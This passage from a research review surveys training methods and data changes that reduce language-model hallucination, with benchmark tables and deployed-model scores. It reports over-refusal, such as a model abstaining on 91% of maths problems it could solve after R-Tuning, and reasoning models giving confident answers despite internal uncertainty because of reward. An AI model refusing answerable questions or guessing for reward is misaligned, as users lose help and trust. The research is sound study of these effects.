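If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the probability of being right, p, is above 50%. If an abstention scores r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + r)/2. A two-way reward gives −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers, so it favours guessing, as accuracy-only tests do.

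The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With the three-way reward, that average is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention therefore scores above the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If a group has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.25, so training makes abstention more likely. If four are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.25, and training makes abstention less likely.

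Wei and colleagues trained models on the question-answering benchmark CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights when it answered from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
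| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

Models trained with R-Tuning and with the three-way reward abstained about equally often, but only the three-way reward made the remaining answers more reliable than the untrained model's. Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning differs from the original in that it replaces the answer with "I don't know" for questions the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. Those labels stay fixed during training, whereas GRPO keeps comparing the model's current answers. Wei and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why giving extra credit for abstaining on questions the model could not answer before training did not improve on the simple three-way reward.

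When the model also had retrieved documents, the two-way reward gave 52.2% right answers and 47.7% wrong ones, and the three-way reward gave 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. The three-way reward is better in this setting if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the credit for a right one.

It also helped with questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, where a model is more likely to just pick one. Wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly because the model got more questions right. However, the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 103 questions, and those questions came from the benchmark used for training.

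Changing the reward for abstention moved the results in the direction that the formula predicts. These figures are for CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of zero because it gives the best score when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model in the last row would lead, with 51.6 points to 49.2, so the best reward depends on how the developer values an abstention. *TIAR* (2026) describes a scheme in which the user makes this choice by setting a risk level t between 0 and 1. An abstention then earns 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when p is above t. This is the threshold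 scoring from the section on theory, applied during training.

If every reply in a GRPO group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered correctly. *KARL* (2026) warns that fixed three-way rewards can make training collapse into too much abstention, because groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. GRPO also cannot teach abstention to a model that never abstains, since there is nothing to reinforce. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of abstention beforehand can help, if done carefully. It also found that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

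Calibration rewards are an alternative to a fixed threshold. The model states a confidence q with its answer, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that confidence. With 1 point for a right answer, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

This reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. The model therefore gains by stating its confidence honestly and choosing the answer most likely to be right. The developer still has to decide which answers to withhold.

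### Refusing questions the model could answer

The worst case of over-refusal in Wei and colleagues' tests involved GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training domain. The Llama model solved 83.0% of them before R-Tuning. Afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. When trained with the three-way reward instead, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

The abstention labels may not be the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning without them also cut the share solved to 16.3%, probably by teaching the model to give an answer without working it out. R-Tuning used the same kind of fine-tuning, so many of its abstentions may have replaced answers that would have been wrong after this training, but the user still loses a skill that the model had before it.

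Measured abstention can also depend on the format of the test. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) studied questions with "Unknown" as an extra option. Replacing that word with an irrelevant one, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed how often models chose the option by at most 6.2 points, so some of those choices evidently had little to do with what the option said. A test of abstention training therefore needs answerable questions in the same format, to show whether the model chooses the extra option indiscriminately.

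### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason before they answer made them worse at noticing when a question has no answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog, and states the prescribed dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Asking for clarification counts as abstaining.

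On questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the versions from which developers had trained them. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. The models often invented details missing from the questions. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models. The benchmark uses a small model to recognise abstentions, and that model's judgements agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

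Kirichenko and colleagues also tested abstention in Tülu 3, an open model, at successive stages of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention in most categories but worsened it on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. This is further evidence that a model trained to abstain on some kinds of question does not always abstain on new kinds. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention overall.

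The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. These findings suggest that models answer because of the reward, rather than because they fail to notice the problem. Wei and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation more directly. With the same algorithm and questions, the two-way reward eliminated abstention and the three-way reward more than tripled it.

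The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), using mostly newer models from six families and a prompt that warned of missing information. Reasoning models still did worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in versions of the models without reasoning training. On unanswerable questions, they needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but they kept reasoning after that point.

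Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small reasoning models with a reward that penalises reasoning past that point:

$$r=0.5+0.5\,\mathrm{acc}-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct reply and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences of reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model first identifies missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences, its reward is 0.625. Stopping after 20 sentences raises the reward to 0.75.

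Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by about 15 or 18 points (the paper gives two figures), while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. The reasoning also became 44% shorter. But a plain accuracy reward lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points and also improved abstention, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and abstaining on them counted as correct. Including such questions may therefore matter more for abstention than the penalty for long reasoning. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so there is little evidence here that the improvement would carry over to other kinds of unanswerable question.

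## Experiments on the training data, and comparisons with changes to training

Some of the gains described so far came more from the training examples than from a new loss. Adding distractors to the examples helped RAAT's models more than its worst-case loss did, and training on unanswerable questions led small reasoning models to abstain even under a plain accuracy reward. Other researchers have deliberately varied either how often a fact appears or what the examples contain. A few have compared such changes with a new training method on the same test.

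### When models learn facts and when they start to guess

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model of about 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A program wrote every biography afresh from a pool of sentence templates. For each person, the researchers reserved some templates for testing, so the model could not succeed by memorising whole sentences.

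The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each university or birthplace was in the population. Its progress then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after this stall. Changing the weight decay or the learning rate did not alter this pattern.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were absent from the training data. The best possible answer for a stranger is to give each university the probability with which it occurs in the population. Suppose there are two universities, equally common. Giving each 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives one of them 90% for each stranger, with no information about which is right, has an average loss of

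$$\tfrac12(-\ln 0.9)+\tfrac12(-\ln 0.1)\approx 1.20$$

During the stall, the model's loss on people absent from its training data was about as low as possible. Once the model began to learn facts about the people in the training data, its loss on everyone else rose above that level, as it started to give confident, wrong answers about them. In this experiment, early stopping therefore could not have produced a model that had learned the facts and still guessed cautiously about other people. However, the model was less confident about people absent from its training data than about those in it, so a confidence threshold could catch some of the false answers.

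Fine-tuning on biographies of new people destroyed much of the model's stored information about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay, which mixes old biographies into the new data, reduced the final loss of information but did not prevent the early drop. The model's attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network without attention layers behaved the same way, so the damage probably occurs in the feed-forward layers.

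Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original data did not cause this collapse. Accuracy on 120,000 of them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The model had already stored some information about these people, and more training on them strengthened that information.

### Varying the share of facts that appear once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination depends on the monofact rate and on miscalibration, the two quantities in Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 statements from a film database. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.

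To vary the monofact rate, they gave each fact a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution and then drew the training statements from the enlarged collection. In this distribution, the share of facts with more than x copies is

$$x^{-\gamma}$$

If γ is 1, one fact in ten gets more than ten copies. If γ is 3, only one in a thousand does, so many more facts appear only once in the training data.

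As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It rose only half as fast as the monofact rate because miscalibration, which lowers the bound, rose too. Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide and do not estimate exact coefficients, because these varied widely between kinds of model. The size of the training set was fixed, so the data with a low monofact rate contained fewer different facts, and part of the reduction in hallucination may come from the model having less to learn.

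Their second experiment avoids this problem by holding the monofact rate fixed. After training a bigram model, they counted some of its training statements one extra time. Repeating 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Repeating every statement had no effect, because it left all the probabilities unchanged.

A small invented example shows why partial repetition works. Suppose the training data consist of two statements, "Film A, drama, 1994" and "Film B, drama, 2003". A bigram model looks only at the word "drama" when it chooses the year, so it gives each year 50% and half of its statements are false. Now suppose the first statement appears ten times. The model writes about Film A with probability 10/11 and gives 1994 with probability 10/11, so the share of true statements is

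$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^2\approx 83\%$$

The hallucination rate has fallen from 50% to 17%, but the model is now miscalibrated because it writes mostly about Film A, although both films are equally common in the source. Its knowledge has not improved. When asked for the year of each film, it is wrong 9% of the time about Film A and 91% of the time about Film B, so its average error rate is still 50%.

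### Repeating 5% of the examples in language models

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models on invented biographies. They measured hallucination in text the models wrote freely and, separately, how often the models incorrectly completed sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is".

The largest effect was in T5-small. The model was trained normally for two thirds of the run on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%. The error rate on the sentence completions stayed near its level before the change, whereas under ordinary training it kept falling slowly while hallucination remained high. A developer who uses this method therefore gives up some further learning in return for less hallucination.

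In the two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10%. The timing was the other way round for the two T5 models, and repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four. Miao and Kearns conjecture that the architecture explains the difference. T5 has separate networks for reading and writing, while GPT-2 uses a single network, as most chatbots do. The smaller reduction in GPT-2 is probably the better guide to current models.

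They report a significant reduction in six of eight settings, but the test they describe compares miscalibration, not the hallucination rate, before and after the repetition.

Repetition raises the model's confidence in some facts, so it is less likely to make statements in which it has low confidence. Like other ways of keeping to familiar facts, this helps only when the model can choose its subject. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may state the repeated facts too often. They chose the examples to repeat at random, and expect that repeating facts seen only once would work better.

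### What this means for deduplication

Developers usually remove duplicates before training, and Lamba and colleagues recommend this to reduce hallucination. The main evidence for the practice, however, concerns memorisation and overall performance. According to *Merlin* (2026), a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues found that removing exact repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Duplicated text made up between 6.7% and 21.7% of each of three common collections. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites several studies in which careful deduplication often improved overall performance.

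Repeating a small part of the data can also do harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which this made models worse at predicting new text, and the harm did not grow steadily with the amount of repetition. The remedy in the T5 experiment also repeats a small pool of data, but both findings can be true because the T5 result concerns false statements about arbitrary facts, not the prediction of new text.

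Miao and Kearns therefore give a reason to keep some repetition in the training data, but not to abandon deduplication. A copied advertisement and a second page confirming someone's birth date both repeat information, but only the page with the birth date helps a model learn a fact. A developer could remove copied pages and keep, or add, different pages that state the same fact. Miao and Kearns repeated whole examples, so their results do not show whether stating a fact in varied ways would reduce hallucination as much.

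### Relabelling what the model does not know

Changing the content of the examples can affect hallucination without changing how often facts appear. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provided early evidence. Their idea is that a model cannot easily learn the right reply to each unfamiliar example, so it learns one reply that does tolerably well on all of them:

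$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in U} L(P,s_i)$$

U is the set of unfamiliar examples, s_i is the target reply or reward for example i, and P is a single distribution of replies for the whole set. The model falls back on P when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. For questions unfamiliar to the model, the right answer was B half the time and C the other half. The less familiar the subject of a new question, the closer the model came to giving B and C a probability of one half each.

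They also fine-tuned the model on TriviaQA in three ways. When trained on the true answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random questions, it abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the subject, so the effect depended on which questions had the labels.

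Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. As in Wei and colleagues' later experiment, the outcome depended on the reward for abstaining. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions when abstaining earned 0, but it guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points.

The longest experiment tested reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Kang and colleagues trained one on answers written by GPT-3.5 and another on answers written by Llama 2 itself. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so the second reward model learned to give low scores when it was uncertain. The researchers then used each reward model in the same reinforcement learning procedure. In summaries of films and books, 45% of the claims were true after ordinary fine-tuning, 54% after reinforcement learning with the first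 reward model, and 80% with the second. For biographies, the figures were 47%, 53% and 64%.

Changing the reward model's data thus made more difference than adding reinforcement learning with the first reward model. But the second reward model had also trained on text similar to what it later scored, so its caution about unfamiliar subjects may not explain the whole gain.

### Training on the model's own text

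If unfamiliar examples cause hallucination, even accurate training text can be harmful. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with fine-tuning on text the model had written. The researchers split the model's text into single claims, removed the doubtful ones and rejoined the rest. One filter checked each claim against Wikipedia. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states to predict whether a claim is true. The researchers kept the number of claims equal across the main conditions because shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors.

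The table gives the results for biographies written by Mistral, with 7 billion weights.

| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

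The model's own text with the probe beat Wikipedia text by 12 to 37 points in all nine combinations of three models and three subjects. Its lead over the same text checked against Wikipedia was smaller, at 0.1 to 7.9 points.

About half of Mistral's total improvement also occurred when the researchers chose at random which claims to keep. Much of the benefit therefore came from shorter answers and more refusals. An answer contained about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones before fine-tuning, and about 8 and 2.5 after the best training. The shorter answers suit a reader who wants a few reliable facts, but they lose a lot of detail. The test also counts a true claim as unsupported if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it.

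### Filtering compared with preference training

Developers more often start from a public set of instructions and replies. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, tried to find the replies in such a set that a model already knows. They had the model answer each instruction several times, then measured how consistent the answers were and how many agreed with the reply in the dataset. Selecting examples by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the model worse at following instructions, so they combined the familiarity ranking with a quality ranking.

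When the model was trained on all 52,002 examples of the Alpaca dataset, 42.4% of the claims in its biographies were true. Training on only the best 5% of the examples raised this to 50.3%. Three earlier filters that select for quality instead of familiarity reached 47.9% to 48.2% with the same number of examples. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on selecting for familiarity, perhaps because a smaller dataset contains fewer unfamiliar facts.

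The same test included two methods that train on preferences between more and less factual answers. They reached 47.2% and 48.3%, so filtering to 5% of the examples did better than either. Filtering to 10%, however, reached only 46.8%. On questions with supplied documents, the larger selections did better than the 5% one. The best amount of data may therefore differ between factual and faithfulness hallucination.

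### Cleaning compared with a loss that ignores hard examples

Loss truncation tries to filter the data during training. If the loss on an example, ℓ, is above a cutoff c, the program ignores that example:

$$L=\ell\cdot\mathbf 1[\ell<c]$$

Loss truncation assumes that faulty examples have a high loss. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, compared it with cleaning the data directly. They fine-tuned BART, an older summarisation model, on five datasets of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an output as a hallucination if it contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was missing from the source. The table shows the percentage of such outputs.

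| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by names and numbers | Faulty sentences removed | Faulty examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
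| XSum (news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Neither approach was better in every case. Loss truncation worked poorly on news because the loss hardly distinguished good examples from bad ones. After one pass through XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for faulty examples and 0.043 for the others. A model soon learns to give some probability to names from outside the article, so summaries that contain them no longer have a high loss.

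Calculating the cutoff from names and numbers alone helped on two datasets. On Cochrane, it also cut the word overlap with the reference summaries from 44.7 to 21.8, so the outputs may have become less useful. Removing faulty examples left only 245 of Cochrane's 3,568 examples. On CNN/Daily Mail, removing single sentences halved the hallucination rate while keeping 99% of the examples. However, this comparison favours cleaning because the cleaning program and the test used the same definition of a fault.

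### Crossing data with method

The pilot experiment for FLAME, a method for making chatbots more factual, crosses training data with training method. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, used both ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of replies to a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

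As before, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen earlier version, and a higher β keeps the two closer together. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the earlier version did.

Llama 2 wrote some of the training biographies alone and others with a search tool. The biographies written with the tool had 55% true claims, compared with 39% for the others. After training, the model wrote biographies without the tool.

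| Method | Training biographies | True claims | True and false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.1% | 14.4 and 22.0 |
| Supervised | Its own | 37.9% | 13.4 and 21.8 |
| Supervised | With search | 35.7% | 13.5 and 23.7 |
| DPO | Its own, more factual preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 and 20.7 |
| DPO | With search, preferred to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 and 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate biographies produced the less accurate model under both methods. The difference was 2 points in supervised training and 18 in DPO. Whether DPO reduces hallucination therefore depends on which preference pairs it uses. A likely reason for the large drop is that the pairs reward the model for sounding like a writer who has looked things up, when it can't look anything up.

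Lin and colleagues applied the full method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the supervised stage, they replaced human replies to factual questions with the model's own replies. In the DPO stage, they added pairs that favoured the more factual of two answers. The table shows the share of true claims in biographies.

| Supervised stage | Ordinary pairs | Factual pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 42.3% | 44.9% |
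| Own replies to factual questions | 46.3% | 47.9% |

The supervised data added 3 to 4 points and the factual pairs about 2. The training losses were the same in all four cells, so the whole gain came from the data. With both changes, false claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and true ones rose from 24.6 to 25.9. In a test of general helpfulness, a judge model preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so the training did not seem to make the model less helpful.

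### An independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They also found a gain in factual accuracy, but at 2.6 points it was about half the original size. They did not reproduce the helpfulness result, as the judge preferred the new model only 37.7% of the time. They had to substitute some components that the original researchers had not released, which may explain part of the difference.

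They then applied FLAME and four other methods to the same newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and scored each resulting model on the same four tests. None of the methods substantially improved the model. After FLAME, 33.8% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the four methods whose supervised stage was scored separately, the second stage of preference training or reinforcement learning changed accuracy on short questions by only 0.7 points at most, and precision on long answers by less than three points. The supervised examples largely determined the length and form of the answers. In FAITH, supervised training on short answers cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and the reinforcement learning that followed left it at 3.

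These negative results have limits. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, updated only small add-on matrices, and gave one method about a tenth of its original training steps. Llama 3.1's developer had already fine-tuned it, so it may have had less to gain than the older models.

They also found that a published score can hide a change in how often a model refuses to answer. The model released with the KnowRL method raised accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only because accuracy was calculated without counting refusals. Right answers fell from 9 to 2, while refusals rose from 10% to 93%. Wrong answers must have fallen from about 440 to 33, so the model did make fewer confident errors.

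### Corrected answers as preference pairs

In *RAG-HAT*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) used corrected answers to train a model that reads retrieved documents. Their procedure, Hallucination Aware Tuning, has three steps.

1. A detector finds statements in the model's answers that the documents do not support, and describes what is wrong.
2. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the answers to remove these statements.
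3. DPO trains the model to prefer each corrected answer to the original.

Human raters found unsupported content in 34.4% of answers from Qwen1.5, a model with 4 billion weights, before training and in 25.7% afterwards. The detector measured a larger drop, from 36.9% to 22.7%, but it had also helped to select the training data.

Letting the untrained model try once more when the detector flagged an answer was simpler and achieved much of the same reduction. As measured with GPT-4 Turbo, the hallucination rate fell from 51.3% to 44.2%, compared with 41.3% after training, but retrying takes more time for each answer.

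Song and colleagues noticed that the trained model tended to write less, so they added pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer with one sentence deleted. Human raters preferred the final model's answers 40.8% of the time and the original model's 33.2% of the time.

### The comparisons side by side

The table converts the scores into error rates where possible. "Data" means that the training examples changed and "objective" that the loss changed.

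| Study and model | Baseline | Change | Error measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Kearns, T5-small | Ordinary fine-tuning | Data: 5% of examples repeated late | False statements in free writing: down about 40% | Recall stops improving |
| Miao and Kearns, GPT-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Data: examples repeated early | Same measure: down 8–10% | Late repetition increases errors |
| Kang and colleagues, Llama 2 (7B) | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | Data: reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | False claims in plot summaries: 46% → 20% | Less detail on unfamiliar works |
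| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Mistral (7B) | Wikipedia text | Data: own text, filtered by probe | Unsupported claims in biographies: 45% → 23% | Declines 29% of requests, up from 27% |
| Si and colleagues, Alpaca data | All examples | Data: best 5% | False claims in biographies: 58% → 50% | Several sampled answers per example |
| Si and colleagues, Alpaca data | All examples | Both: factual preference pairs | Same measure: 58% → 52–53% | Extra preference data |
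| Flores and Cohan, BART on CNN/Daily Mail | Ordinary training | Objective: loss truncation | Summaries with unsupported items: 68% → 59% | Slightly less overlap with references |
| Flores and Cohan, BART on CNN/Daily Mail | Ordinary training | Data: faulty sentences removed | Same measure: 68% → 32% | 1% of examples lost |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama 2 (70B) | Standard two-stage training | Data: both stages | False claims in biographies: 58% → 52% | Less helpful in the reproduction |
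| Amatya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (8B) | No extra training | Both: FLAME | Unsupported claims in biographies: 65% → 66% | Fewer supported claims |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen1.5 (4B) | No extra training | Both: corrected answers and DPO | Answers with unsupported content: 34% → 26% | GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the answers |

Methods can be compared directly only if their rows share a measure and a baseline. Even the biography scores are based on different names, models and checking programs. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed.

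### Where data and method overlap

Changes to the data are hard to separate from changes to training. In a preference dataset, for example, the preferred and rejected replies are data, but they also determine what the DPO loss rewards. The pairs with a deleted sentence in Hallucination Aware Tuning penalise short answers, although Song and colleagues did not change the loss formula. The loss also includes some regularisation because it uses a frozen earlier model. Measuring the effect of the corrected answers alone would require fine-tuning the same model on them with the ordinary loss, and Song and colleagues' results do not include that comparison.

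Loss truncation crosses the line from the other side, since a change to the loss decides which examples the model learns from.

Training a model on its own text is also close to regularisation. Let p₀ be the model's output distribution before fine-tuning and p its distribution during fine-tuning. The average loss on replies y sampled from p₀ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}[-\log p(y\mid x)]=\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)+H(p_0)$$

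The last term, the entropy of the earlier model's replies, does not change during training. Lowering this loss is therefore the same as lowering a KL penalty on those prompts, which is how self-distillation protects old facts. This may partly explain why a model's own replies do less damage than better-informed text from elsewhere. Filtering out the false claims changes the target, so training no longer pulls the model back towards everything it used to say.

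## What deployed models show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed one part of a model's training and measured the effect. Outsiders studying the commercial models that most people use can only test the finished product and read what the developer discloses.

### Answers from memory

In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' test from the first section, models answer from memory, without web search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

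Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, reported in November 2025 that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses the revised question set of October 2026, lists net scores of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

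If s is the net score and h is the test's hallucination rate (wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully right), the share of right answers is

$$a=\frac{s+h}{1+h}$$

and the share of wrong answers is a − s. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54% and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 0.65/1.11 = 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The table gives the same breakdown for other models. The scores come from Artificial Analysis for Gemini 3 and 3.1, from Artificial Analysis for GPT-5.5, and from Artificial Analysis (2026) for the first two Claude rows. Several entries are calculated from rounded figures and may be a point or two off.

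| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Old | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Old | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Old | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Old | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Old | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | New | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
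| Gemini 4 Carbon | New | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answered more of the new questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 times the credit for a right one. At the setting that scored 48, Opus 5.5 gave at most 66% right answers and at most 18% wrong ones.

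According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the old question set with 44 points but was not in the top three for accuracy or for a low hallucination rate. Those rankings imply that it answered about 50% to 65% of the questions correctly and about 6% to 21% incorrectly.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, vary just as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% on the old questions, while GLM-5.2 had a rate of 28%.

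Small differences between these scores mean little. Fable 5.1 scored 43 points on the old questions and 46 on the new ones, although most models' scores fell. Some answers credited to Fable 5 also come from the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic passes it the questions that a safety filter flags. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, including some AA-Omniscience questions. There is little sign that developers have trained on the published questions, since 86 models scored almost the same on those as on the unpublished ones.

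### Knowing more and guessing less

A more accurate model knows the answers to more questions, but it may still guess at most of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate than earlier models, yet The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro then cut the rate almost in half by abstaining far more often, while its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

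Fable 5.1 went the other way. Compared with Fable 5, its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and its hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate times the share of questions the model did not get right:

$$0.636\times 34.6\%\approx 22.0\%,\qquad 0.726\times 32.8\%\approx 23.8\%$$

At the old hallucination rate, the higher accuracy would have lowered wrong answers to 20.9%, but the greater readiness to answer added about 3 percentage points. Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the score would have fallen by 3.6.

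Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests. Mythos 5.1, the version of this model with fewer restrictions, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Similarly, Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

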